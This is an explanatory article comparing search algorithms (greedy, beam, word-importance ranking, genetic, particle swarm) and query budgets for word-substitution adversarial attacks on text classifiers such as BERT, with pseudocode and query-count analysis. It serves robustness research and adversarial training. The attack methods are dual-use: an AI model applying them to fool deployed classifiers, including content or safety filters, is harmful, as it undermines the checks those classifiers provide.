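# Comparing Search Algorithms and Query Budgets for Word-Level Text Attacks

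## What a word-substitution attack searches and what a query is

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. Word-substitution attacks, also known as word-level attacks, create these inputs by replacing words with near-synonyms. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) applied the black-box setting, which researchers had previously studied on images, to text. In this setting, the attacker cannot look inside the victim model and can see only its outputs.

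*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical example. The one-sentence review reads "The movie 's biggest is its complete and utter lack of tension" (a noun seems to be missing after "biggest"), and the victim model labelled it negative. One attack flipped the label to positive by replacing "lack" with "absence" and "tension" with "stress". A second flipped it by replacing "biggest" with "great" and "lack" with "want". A third flipped it by replacing only "lack" with "dearth".

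Whether a swap preserves the meaning is a matter of judgment. A film with a complete absence of stress can sound pleasant, for example, so the classifier's output may have been reasonable. An attack that tries thousands of texts has to use an automatic test to make that judgment.

### The four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, the paper behind an open-source Python library of the same name, split every attack into four parts:

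- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier the usual goal is any wrong label (an untargeted attack), though an attacker may insist on one particular wrong label.
- The transformation proposes replacement words. Each proposal for a given position is a candidate: "stress" was a candidate for "tension".
- The constraints are yes-or-no tests that a changed text must pass to count as valid.
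- The search algorithm picks which changed texts to try, and in what order. Greedy search, beam search and genetic algorithms are all examples.

The constraints stand in for the human reader. A companion paper, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), sorts them into four categories and illustrates each with a change to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. A version full of odd characters breaks the constraint on overlap because it strays too far from the original spelling. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the fourth constraint, because a reader would suspect that someone had tampered with the line.

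Whether a substitution preserves the correct label depends on the task, too. Zang and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses a person's gender. Changing "she" to "he" flips the prediction, but the new prediction is correct, so the attack is invalid. In practice, attackers rely on proxies, such as requiring that a replacement have the same part of speech as the original word, or that a sentence encoder (a separate neural network) rate the two texts as sufficiently similar.

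The transformation and the constraints together fix a set of texts, the search space. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write it as

S(x) = { T(x) | C_j(x, T(x)) for every j from 1 to m }

Here x is the original text, T(x) is any text that the transformation can produce from x, and C_1 to C_m are the constraints, each of which is either true or false. The adversarial examples are the members of S(x) that also meet the goal. The transformation, constraints and goal determine which adversarial examples exist for x, so the search algorithm affects only whether the attacker finds one and how much work that takes.

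### Why nobody tries every text

If each word in a 10-word sentence has 5 candidate replacements, there are 6 options at each position, counting the original word. That makes 6^10 possible texts, or 60,466,175 excluding the unchanged original. For W words with T candidates each, Yoo and colleagues give the general formula (T+1)^W − 1.

At a thousand texts a second, the victim model would take about 17 hours to classify every version of that sentence, and more than a hundred thousand years for a sentence of 20 words.

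The formula gives an upper limit because constraints rule out some texts, attacks usually leave function words such as "the" unchanged, and many words have fewer than T candidates. But the number of possible texts still grows exponentially with the length of the text, so exhaustive search remains impractical for anything much longer than a phrase.

In most of the 60 million texts, nearly every word has changed. Only 50 have a single replacement and 1,125 have exactly two, so an attacker could check every one- or two-word change to the sentence. For a 152-word review, these counts rise to 760 and 286,900. Longer texts give the attacker far more chances to flip the label, but checking them all takes far more queries.

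Every practical attack therefore uses a heuristic, which searches a small part of S(x) and uses the results to choose where to search next. A heuristic can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so a failed attack does not show that the victim model is safe on that input.

### The score

To decide where to look next, the algorithm needs some measure of progress. Yoo and colleagues use

score(x') = 1 − F_y(x')

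where x' is a changed text, y is the correct label of the original, and F_y(x') is the probability that the victim model assigns to that label. The formula assumes that y is still the right answer for x', and the constraints are there to make that plausible.

*TextAttack* gives an example in which a sentiment classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. Swapping one word raises the score from 0.01 to about 1. Most replacements change the score less, perhaps from 0.08 to 0.30. The label stays the same, but because the score rose, the algorithm can keep that replacement and build on it.

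With two classes, the label flips once the score passes 0.5, but with three it may not. If the correct label has a probability of 0.40 and the other two have 0.30 each, the score is 0.60 and the model is still right. The score guides the search, but the goal function uses only the label to determine whether the attack has succeeded.

### Queries, budgets and success

A query is one text submitted to the victim model for a prediction. Every text that the search scores counts as a query, including texts that could never be the final result, such as a copy of the input with one word deleted to see how much that word matters. Constraint checks do not count, because the attacker can run its own sentence encoder or part-of-speech tagger without submitting the text to the victim model.

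Yoo and colleagues use the number of queries as a proxy for running time. This number does not depend on hardware, but it leaves out the time spent on constraint checks.

A query budget is the largest number of queries allowed per input. *LBA* (2026) includes it in the problem definition, where the attacker has to find a good adversarial text for an input x within η queries. *BufferSearch* (2023) calls the same cap Q_max. An attack that would have succeeded on its 501st query counts as a failure under a budget of 500, so a success rate reported without a budget is incomplete.

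The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds a valid changed text that flips the prediction. Evaluators normally attack only inputs that the victim model classified correctly, since the others are already misclassified. Papers on defences often report accuracy under attack instead, which is the model's accuracy after all successful changes are applied. It is easy to convert between the two measures. For example, if a model is right on 90% of clean inputs and the attack succeeds on 60% of those, its accuracy under attack is 36%. Query counts are harder to compare across papers, partly because authors average them differently.

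### Probabilities or only a label

The score requires probabilities, which not every victim model returns. In the score-based setting, the model returns a probability for each class, while in the label-only setting it returns only the predicted class. *SEP-Attack* (2026) calls these the soft-label and hard-label settings, and other papers call label-only attacks "decision-based".

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, explain why the label-only setting is harder. The attacker sees only a criterion that equals 1 if the model gets the text wrong and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the replacement that took the score from 0.08 to 0.30 would leave the label at "negative", as would most other swaps. The attacker cannot tell a useful replacement from a useless one until the label flips. Their attack therefore starts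 by replacing words at random until the model errs, then restores as much of the original text as it can while the error persists.

They also argue that the label-only setting is the realistic one, because attackers cannot count on seeing confidence scores. That surely depends on the service, since some systems do return probabilities. A developer testing their own model always has these probabilities, so score-based search is the natural choice there because it uses all the available information.

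### The recurring data sets

Three English data sets are common in comparisons of search algorithms. The average lengths below come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, one of the most widely used word-substitution attacks.

| Data set | What the model has to decide | Labels | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (Movie Reviews) | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | 20 words |
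| SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) | How a second sentence relates to a first | 3 | 8 words |
| Yelp polarity | Whether a customer review is positive or negative | 2 | 152 words |

SNLI takes its sentences from image captions. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the model classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Zang and colleagues change only the hypothesis, so the search has very few words it can replace.

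Small shifts in meaning also matter more here than in a review. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid running in a red hat and the hypothesis "a kid is running". Changing "kid" to "girl" in the hypothesis makes the correct answer neutral. The same swap in a film review would probably not change the sentiment.

### Where the candidates come from

Word embeddings are one source of candidate substitutes. An embedding represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. GloVe is a widely used set of such vectors. Antonyms also occur in similar contexts, so the neighbours of "good" may well include "bad". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) describes how to adjust the vectors after training so that known synonyms move together and known antonyms move apart. An attack then takes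 a word's nearest neighbours as its candidates. TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word, a standard measure of how closely two vectors align, exceeds 0.7.

WordNet is a lexical database of English that lists synonyms. Its candidates are curated, but there are few of them, and many words have none.

HowNet labels over a hundred thousand English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if some sense of the first has the same sememes as some sense of the second.

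Zang and colleagues compare the substitutes each source gives for "pie" in a sentence about a pie dish. WordNet gave none. The embedding method, which also filtered its candidates with a language model, gave "tart", "pizza", "apple", "cake", "cheesecake" and "shoemaker" (presumably by way of "cobbler"). HowNet gave more than 60, including "cake", "chocolate", "popcorn" and "ham". Zang and colleagues consider many of these suitable and count that in HowNet's favour. But ham is not a synonym of pie, and with such a long list the attack relies heavily on its constraints to reject unsuitable words.

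On one-sentence film reviews, Zang and colleagues counted an average of 3.1 candidates per word from WordNet, 3.3 from the filtered embeddings and 11.0 from HowNet. By the formula for the size of the search space, ten words with 3 candidates each give about a million changed texts, and ten words with 11 candidates each give about 62 billion. The choice of dictionary alone makes the search space about 59,000 times larger.

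### Who needs the comparison

Anyone who measures robustness needs a strong search, because an attack gives only a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is. A weak search misses adversarial examples, so the model looks more robust than it is. Evaluators still depend on the older attacks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) proposes a defence and tests it against TextFooler and attacks based on genetic search, particle swarm optimization and word importance. It uses only 1,000 sampled test inputs per data set because the attacks require a lot of computation. A faster search would cover more inputs in the same computing time.

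The number of queries matters more to developers who train on adversarial examples. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model's own training texts, adds the results to the training data or replaces the originals with them, and often repeats the process as the model changes. With 10,000 training texts, a search that uses 100 queries per text takes a million queries each round, while one that uses 5,000 takes fifty million. Yoo and colleagues point out that a developer may well accept a lower success rate in order to use fewer queries.

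The comparison also helps estimate what an outsider could do to a deployed system, whose operator may charge for queries, limit them or notice an unusual number of them. *SEP-Attack* argues that query-based attacks need more queries than real applications are likely to permit. This claim favors the paper's own method, which transfers adversarial texts from other models, and the practical limit on queries varies by service. The most useful measure here is the success rate within a stated query budget, given the kind of answer the service returns.

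## Holding the search space fixed

An attack's success rate rises when its search algorithm gets better at finding adversarial examples or when its search space contains more of them. Suppose a new attack flips 80% of inputs where an older one flipped 60%. If the new attack uses a different search algorithm and also accepts looser synonyms, those two numbers don't show how much of the gain came from the search. Yoo and colleagues point out that researchers who proposed new search algorithms often changed the transformation or the constraints at the same time.

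### Comparisons that changed both at once

TextFooler is a greedy attack that ranks words by importance and replaces them one at a time. Jin and colleagues presented it as more successful than earlier attacks, including the genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*.

The two attacks searched different sets of texts. In the settings that Zang and colleagues list, the genetic attack took a word's 8 nearest neighbours in the embedding and used a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, to keep the 4 that best fitted the context. TextFooler filtered its list of up to 50 neighbours with a part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder. A text with ten replaceable words has about 10 million variants with 4 candidates per word, and about 10^17 with 50 before TextFooler's filters are applied. Those filters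 surely remove a great many variants, but there is no reason to expect the remaining set to match the genetic attack's.

Published descriptions of the same attack give different thresholds. For TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity between swapped words, Jin and colleagues give 0.7 and Morris and colleagues give 0.5. For the genetic attack, Morris and colleagues give a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75, while Zang and colleagues give a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 for vectors of length one. A squared distance of 0.5 would correspond to a cosine of exactly 0.75, which may explain the mismatch.

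*Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) makes a larger change. Its attack uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which proposes a change to one word, then accepts or rejects it at random, favouring texts that are likely under a language model and that the victim model misclassifies. The language model also supplies 30 candidates for each position, which have to fit the surrounding words but don't have to mean the same as the original word. The black-box version can also insert and delete words.

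On SNLI, this version succeeded on 86.6% of inputs with an average of 682 queries, compared with 76.8% and 972 queries for the genetic algorithm. But in one of these successes, the victim model made no mistake. The premise describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. The attack changed the hypothesis from "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car", and the model correctly changed its prediction from entailment to neutral.

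Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a limit on embedding distance. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, they forbade changes to sentiment words and negations, and the black-box sampler and the genetic algorithm tied at 98.7%. A tie so close to 100% is weak evidence about the search. Still, the ten-point lead appeared only on SNLI, where the attack was free to change the correct answer. Volunteers checked the labels of 40 IMDB examples but ranked the SNLI examples only for fluency. Yoo and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark because they could not replicate its results.

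The same confusion can affect tests of defences. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) uses the genetic attack and a greedy attack called PWWS. The genetic attack's language model removes about 65% of the candidates on average, but PWWS has no such filter. If a model holds up better against the genetic attack, the shorter candidate lists may be the reason.

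### Greedy and genetic search under equal constraints

Morris and colleagues first checked how well the two attacks met their own aims. Human judges rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 standing for "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. An automatic grammar checker found that 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. The opening of one review, "A grating, emaciated flick", became "A grates, lanky flick". Neither attack was looser on both measures, although the two sets of texts came from attacks on different victim models.

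They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints, and called the result TFAdjusted. Based on surveys, they set the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentence encodings. They also added the grammar checker. The victim model was BERT, a pretrained language network that developers adapt to a particular task. The table gives success rates in percent, including those for TFAdjusted with one constraint removed at a time.

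| Data set | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Without word similarity | Without sentence similarity | Without grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 | 11.6 |
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 | 5.8 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 |

The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the effect. The tighter settings also raised the average ratings for meaning preservation to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three data sets that judges rated, so many of TextFooler's earlier successes probably did not preserve the meaning.

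Separating the constraints from the search let Morris and colleagues give both algorithms the same constraints. On MR, greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of inputs and genetic search on 95.0% under TextFooler's constraints, and on 10.6% and 12.0% under tighter ones. Genetic search succeeded more often in both cases, contrary to what the original comparison had implied, but it also used many more queries. It needed about 3,226 per input under TextFooler's constraints, compared with 77 for greedy search, and 4,432 under the tighter constraints, compared with 27.

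They concluded that lenient constraints explained TextFooler's reported advantage. They inferred this by elimination, since they did not run either search under the genetic attack's own constraints. The inference is still fairly convincing, because if greedy search loses whenever the constraints are equal, it can't be the reason TextFooler came out ahead.

The margins between the algorithms are less secure. On 1,000 inputs, 1.4 points amount to 14 texts. The paper also reports two success rates for TextFooler against BERT on MR, 86.6% and 91.1%, and these differ by more than the 3.9 points between greedy and genetic search. Tightening the constraints, by contrast, cost TextFooler 76 points on the same data set. A modest difference in thresholds could easily create or hide a gap of the size that separates the algorithms. (Constraints as tight as TFAdjusted's may also leave too few adversarial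 examples to separate good search from bad.)

### Comparisons that kept the space fixed

Two papers from 2019 did better at holding the search space fixed. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, introduced PWWS and gave every baseline the same WordNet synonyms. For each word, PWWS finds the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct class. It then orders the words by that drop, weighted by how much the prediction depends on the original word.

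A convolutional network had 86.6% accuracy on IMDB before any attack. Random replacement reduced this to 45.4%, and a gradient-based method reduced it to 37.4%. Replacing each word with its best synonym in reading order reduced accuracy to 10.0%. Replacing words in order of saliency instead, meaning their influence on the prediction, reduced it to 9.6%, and PWWS reduced it to 5.5%. Across six pairs of model and data set, PWWS beat the next-best method by 1.6 to 9.5 points.

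Ordering by saliency alone hardly helped. It beat plain reading order on three of the six pairs, tied on one and lost on two. Most of the improvement over random replacement came from choosing the best synonym at each position. This would have been very hard to detect if each method had used its own dictionary.

PWWS can also replace a named entity, such as a place name, with one that is common in texts of other classes. In one example, it flipped the prediction for a negative review by changing the rating "1/10" to "7", which few human readers would consider a synonym. The rival methods also changed numbers in that review, so they evidently had the same option. However, TextAttack's version of PWWS omits entity swaps because they require the full data set and its labels in advance. Two papers that report results for "PWWS" may therefore have used different search spaces.

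Zang and colleagues went further and crossed three search algorithms with three sources of candidates. The algorithms were genetic search, a greedy search based on saliency and particle swarm optimization (PSO), which moves a population of changed texts towards the best ones found so far. The victims were BERT and a BiLSTM, an older recurrent network. SST-2 consists of short film reviews, averaging 17 words. These are the success rates in percent for four of the nine combinations:

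| Victim and data | WordNet, greedy | WordNet, PSO | HowNet, greedy | HowNet, PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 87.2 | 98.7 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| BiLSTM, SST-2 | 73.3 | 79.2 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| BiLSTM, SNLI | 57.7 | 61.8 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| BERT, IMDB | 73.0 | 96.2 | 80.5 | 98.7 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 64.6 | 80.9 | 74.8 | 91.2 |
| BERT, SNLI | 52.7 | 62.6 | 66.3 | 78.9 |

A design like this can separate the effect of the search algorithm from that of the dictionary. Switching from greedy search on WordNet to PSO on HowNet gained 26.6 points against BERT on SST-2. Changing only the algorithm gained 16.3 points, and changing only the dictionary gained 10.2. Against the BiLSTM, the full switch gained 20.5 points, but the algorithm alone gained 5.9 and the dictionary alone 14.4.

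PSO also beat genetic search on WordNet candidates in all six rows, by 2.5 to 10.4 points. Whether greedy or genetic search did better depended on the victim model. With WordNet candidates, genetic search won every time against BERT, but greedy search won on SST-2 and SNLI against the BiLSTM.

The results for genetic search on HowNet are unusable because all six match, to two decimals, the results for PSO on the embedding candidates. Somebody probably copied a row by mistake. The HowNet row is more likely to be the copy, because its SNLI result is slightly lower than the one for genetic search on WordNet, even though HowNet provides about four times as many candidates per word.

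Both papers compared few algorithms, which is their main limitation. Ren and colleagues included neither genetic nor beam search, and Zang and colleagues did not include beam search. Neither paper tabulates queries, so readers can't see how many PSO used to achieve its lead. Yoo and colleagues later compared more algorithms across three search spaces and reported query counts.

### A checklist for a fixed search space

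Anyone running a comparison should hold the following equal. Most violations leave some trace in the published results.

- Candidates: every algorithm needs the same source, the same number per word and the same extras, such as entity swaps or insertions. A longer list tends to raise the success rate and reduce the share of changed words together, which is easy to mistake for better search. When Zang and colleagues moved greedy search from WordNet to HowNet against the BiLSTM on SST-2, success rose from 73.3% to 87.7% and changed words fell from 10.3% to 9.4%.
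- Thresholds: the number, the measure and the reference text all have to match. A looser threshold shows as higher success with lower similarity or fewer valid examples. Zang and colleagues loosened the embedding candidates for genetic search and raised its success against BERT on SST-2 from 66.2% to 83.5%, while the share of successes that kept the correct label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.
- Stop words (the function words that an attack leaves alone): lists vary, and the one Jin and colleagues use includes "none", which can reverse a sentence if an attack replaces it. A results table rarely reveals a difference, although the advantage will probably be largest on short texts. The example texts are a better place to look. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, "on a beach" became "in a beach".
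- Inputs: all algorithms should attack the same correctly classified texts, with the same limits on length. Different input counts or clean accuracies between rows are a warning. If a model is right on 90% of texts and an attack flips 60% of those, counting the texts it already got wrong as successes raises the rate to 64%.
- Repeat changes: either every algorithm may change a word twice or none may. A second replacement can start from the first and drift away from the original. The share of changed words won't reveal this, because two changes at one position count as one. Low similarity alongside few changed words is the sign to look for.
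- Crossover: genetic search and PSO combine two changed texts into a new one, and the new text needs its own constraint check. If one parent has two changed words and the other has two different ones, the child can have four and fail a similarity test that both parents passed. Missing checks show as more changed words and lower similarity for the population-based methods.

Yoo and colleagues found that the original versions of both algorithms skipped this check. Their own genetic search retried a failed crossover up to 20 times and kept one of the parents if every retry failed. Under equal constraints, search algorithms should produce similar changes to the text, as they did in Morris and colleagues' results. Under the tight settings, greedy and genetic search changed 11.1% and 11.0% of the words, and judges rated how well the meaning was preserved at 4.06 and 4.11.

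Two attacks can use the same number as a similarity threshold and still differ in strictness if they measure similarity differently. *Lost In Translation* (2023) lists its attack settings one by one, which is a good model for reporting. For one attack, it sets a minimum angular similarity of 0.84 between sentence encodings. Angular similarity is one minus the angle between two vectors divided by 180 degrees, so this corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.88. An attack with a cosine threshold of 0.84 would therefore allow less similar sentences.

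When an attack makes several changes, it matters which text each new version is compared with. In the pseudocode for TextFooler, the sentence encoder compares it with the current, partly changed text, but Jin and colleagues describe comparing it with the source. Under the pseudocode's rule, small changes can add up. If each step may turn the sentence vector by 18 degrees (an angular similarity of 0.9), five steps could turn it by 90 degrees in the worst case.

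Testing attacks on different sets of inputs sometimes distorts the comparison only slightly. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports results for PWWS on 1,000 randomly chosen test examples and for its own attack on the whole test set. Because the sample is random, it does not favor either attack. At a success rate near 80%, sampling adds a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so only small differences between the attacks are in doubt.

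Descriptions of a new attack can also leave the search space unclear. In *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) write that a randomization mechanism will "enlarge the search space". This could mean that the algorithm reaches more of the texts every method is allowed to use, or that it is allowed to use texts that other methods are not. A higher success rate would be evidence of better search only under the first reading.

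An evaluator can catch many violations by checking every successful text against one shared set of constraints and counting only those that pass. This is slightly unfair to an algorithm that ran under looser rules, because the algorithm stopped at an invalid text and might have found a valid one if it had continued. The check also can't correct for a baseline that had too few candidates to begin with, so that baseline needs to be rerun with more candidates.

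### Algorithms designed for a particular search space

An attack's designer might object that the algorithm and the search space belong together. Perhaps PSO needs long candidate lists to keep the members of its swarm diverse, while greedy search does well with a few close synonyms. Testing PSO on WordNet would then underestimate how well it can perform.

If PSO depended on HowNet, its lead over greedy search should shrink on WordNet. In Zang and colleagues' results for SST-2, the lead barely changed. Against BERT it was 16.4 points on HowNet and 16.3 on WordNet, and against the BiLSTM it was 6.1 and 5.9. On SNLI, the lead was 2.7 points larger on HowNet against BERT but 1.1 points smaller against the BiLSTM. On IMDB, it was smaller on HowNet against both victim models, probably because success rates near 100% limited how large it could be. These results show hardly any sign that PSO and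 HowNet depended on each other, but they cover only one pair of algorithms and two dictionaries, and other pairs may behave differently.

The objection is stronger for Metropolis-Hastings sampling, where the same language model proposes candidates and affects which texts are accepted. A researcher could still separate much of the search space from the search algorithm by giving the genetic algorithm the same 30 candidates, applying one limit on embedding distance to both methods, and switching off insertion and deletion.

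An evaluator who wants the strongest available attack on a model can reasonably let each attack use its own candidates, as long as every final text meets the same standard of validity. The result then describes whole attacks and cannot be attributed to the search algorithm alone. A claim about the algorithm should follow Yoo and colleagues' rule that a new method be tested in the search space of the method it is supposed to improve on. A designer who believes that the new algorithm also needs the new space can test both algorithms in both spaces, which takes four runs instead of the usual two.

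## How the search algorithms work and where their queries go

Greedy search, beam search, word importance ranking (WIR), the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization (PSO) can all run on the same search space with the same score. They differ in which changed texts they submit to the victim model. The query counts below are for a text of 10 words with 5 valid candidates for each word, and they assume that the attack succeeds after three replacements. They leave out the one query that every algorithm needs to score the original text.

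In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, no algorithm may replace the same word twice, and the query counts below follow that rule. W is the number of words in the text, and T is the largest number of candidate replacements for any word. An O(W²T) algorithm needs, at worst, a number of queries proportional to W²T.

### Greedy search

Greedy search tries every possible one-word change, keeps the best one and starts again from the changed text.

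```
current = original text
repeat:
    options = every valid text that changes one more word of current
    if there are no options: stop (failure)
    score every option
    current = the option with the highest score
    if current fools the model: stop (success)
```

In the example, the first pass scores 10 × 5 = 50 texts. A replaced word can't be changed again, so the second pass scores 9 × 5 = 45 texts and the third scores 8 × 5 = 40, for a total of 135 queries.

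A failed attack uses more queries. The best option becomes the current text even if it scores lower than the previous text, so the search continues until it has replaced every word. That takes 50 + 45 + ... + 5 = 275 queries. In general, the total is T × W(W + 1)/2, which is where the W² comes from.

Greedy search can't undo a choice. Suppose that three replacements, A, B and C, affect a two-class model as follows, and that no other replacement helps. (The scores are invented.)

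| Replacements made | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.24 |
| A and B | 0.38 |
| A and C | 0.36 |
| B and C | 0.62 |
| A, B and C | 0.45 |

B and C together would flip the label because their score is above 0.5. But greedy search starts with A, which has the highest score on its own, and adds B, then C. It ends at 0.45 and cannot restore the word that A replaced.

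In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) treat an attack as a set of candidates, with at most one for each position. They describe greedy search as only able to insert candidates into this set, while their method can also delete or exchange them.

How often this matters depends on how strongly the replacements interact. If each replacement always added the same amount to the score regardless of the others, greedy search would find the best combination, constraints aside. Under a weaker condition, submodularity, a replacement never adds more to the score after other replacements than it would have before them. If the score meets this condition and never falls as the search replaces more words, greedy search always reaches at least a fixed fraction of the best possible score.

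Real classifiers can violate submodularity. Liu and colleagues attacked a BERT model trained on IMDB and found a substitution that raised the target class's probability by 2.92 millionths on its own, but 4.77 millionths after another word had been changed to "cinema". This shows that the condition does not always hold, but the probabilities were only about 0.00003, so it is weak evidence about attacks that are close to flipping a label. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers, the family of models that includes BERT, may be approximately submodular. If so, the trap in the table should be fairly rare.

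### Beam search

Beam search reduces the risk of an early mistake by keeping several partly changed texts after each pass. The number it keeps is the beam width, b.

```
beam = [original text]
repeat:
    options = every valid text that changes one more word of a text in beam
    if there are no options: stop (failure)
    score every option
    if the best option fools the model: stop (success)
    beam = the b options with the highest scores
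```

Greedy search is beam search with b = 1, and TextAttack implements it that way. A beam width of 2 is enough to solve the invented example. After the first pass, the beam holds the text with A and the text with B, and the second pass adds C to the text with B. Beam search can still miss a successful pair, but only if neither replacement scores high enough on its own to stay in the beam.

With a beam width of 4, the first pass in the 10-word example still scores 50 texts, because the beam holds only the original. The second pass scores 4 × 45 = 180 and the third 4 × 40 = 160, for a total of 390 queries. A width of 8, the default listed in TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference*, takes 730. If the attack fails, a width of 4 takes 950 queries. With beam width b, each pass after the first takes b times as many queries as in greedy search, so the total is O(bW²T).

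Some of these texts are duplicates. If the beam holds one text with A and another with B, adding B to the first produces the same text as adding A to the second. Four texts with changes at four different positions form six such pairs, so the second pass scores 174 different texts and repeats six of them. The third pass can repeat at most six more if the beam contains no duplicates. Removing all the duplicates would save at most 12 of the 390 queries.

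The duplicates do more harm if they enter the beam. TextAttack's beam search puts all the options into one list and keeps the top b without checking for repeats. Suppose that replacements A, B, C and D, in descending order of effect, each add a fixed amount to the score. After the second pass, the two best texts (A with B, and A with C) each appear twice and fill a beam of width 4. In the third pass, each of the four produces the text with A, B and C, and these copies fill the beam. From then on, the algorithm does the same work as greedy search but scores every text four times.

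In this case, the first three passes score 390 texts, of which only 303 are unique. TextAttack caches the victim model's results by default, so it doesn't have to query the model again for repeats. But duplicates still take up places in the beam, which makes it less varied. Removing them before choosing the top b prevents this, and takes one extra line of code and no queries.

### Word importance ranking

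Greedy search rescans the whole text after every replacement. WIR estimates once how much each word matters, then works through the words in order of importance.

```
order = the words of the original text, most important first
current = original text
for each word in order:
    options = every valid text that replaces this word in current
    if there are no options: go on to the next word
    score every option
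    current = the option with the highest score
    if current fools the model: stop (success)
stop (failure)
```

In Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode, the whole search ends when it reaches a word with no valid candidates. This is presumably a mistake, since many words have no candidates and one near the top of the ranking would stop the attack.

If the ranking takes one query per word, the example needs 10 queries for the ranking and 3 × 5 = 15 for the replacements, or 25 in all. A failed attack needs 10 + 50 = 60 queries. Both parts grow in proportion to the length of the text, so the total is O(WT).

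Yoo and colleagues compare four ways to rank the words, and use a random order as a control. The figures in the last column hold if three replacements are enough under every ordering.

| Ordering | What determines a word's importance | Queries for ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK | Score after a placeholder for an unknown word takes its place | 10 | 25 |
| DEL | Score after deleting the word | 10 | 25 |
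| PWWS | The UNK measure, weighted by the gain from the best candidate | 60 | 75 |
| Gradient | How sensitive the model's loss is to the word | None, but one gradient computation | 15 |
| Random | Nothing | None | 15 |

The UNK and DEL orderings each submit one altered copy of the text for every word. For example, to rank "Perfect" in "Perfect performance by the actor", DEL submits "performance by the actor".

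Yoo and colleagues credit the DEL ordering to TextFooler. However, a comment at the top of TextAttack's WIR code describes the default setting, UNK, as a reimplementation of TextFooler's search. An evaluator who wants to reproduce TextFooler should therefore select deletion explicitly.

A word can be important without being useful to the attacker. Deleting "terrible" from a film review may change the score a lot, but if its candidate replacements are "horrible" and "dreadful", neither is likely to help. UNK and DEL would still rank the word near the top, and WIR would use T queries on it.

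PWWS avoids this problem by trying the candidates before it ranks the words. It uses 10 queries for the UNK measure and 50 for the candidates, a total of 60 before it replaces anything. Yoo and colleagues' pseudocode then scores the candidates again as it reaches each word, which adds 15 queries. The first five of these repeat texts already scored for the ranking. An implementation that stored the best candidate for each word could test each replacement with one query and finish after 63, but it would ignore how earlier replacements affect the choice of later ones.

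When one replacement is enough, PWWS uses more queries than greedy search (65 versus 50), but when two are needed, it uses fewer (70 versus 95). Its advantage therefore depends on attacks that need several replacements, which are less common on short texts.

PWWS converts the UNK scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e to the power of the score. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight can be at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest. The gains from the best candidates can differ by a much larger factor, so they probably mostly determine the order.

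TextAttack's version, however, multiplies the weight by the candidate's score rather than by the increase in score. Suppose the original text scores 0.40 and the best candidates for two words raise it to 0.50 and 0.44. The first gain is 2.5 times the second, but the first score is only 1.14 times the second. If the second word's weight is 1.2 times the first's, the second word ranks higher under TextAttack's rule, although it would rank lower under a rule based on gains. The two rules agree more closely when the original score is near zero, as it is when the model is very confident.

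The gradient ordering requires access to the victim model's internals, so developers can use it to test their own models but outside attackers can't use it. The gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, measures how quickly the loss would change if a word's vector moved slightly. A word with a large gradient has a strong influence on the prediction. TextAttack averages the gradient over the pieces into which the model splits the word, then takes the size of the result. Ranking all the words takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, whatever the length of the text.

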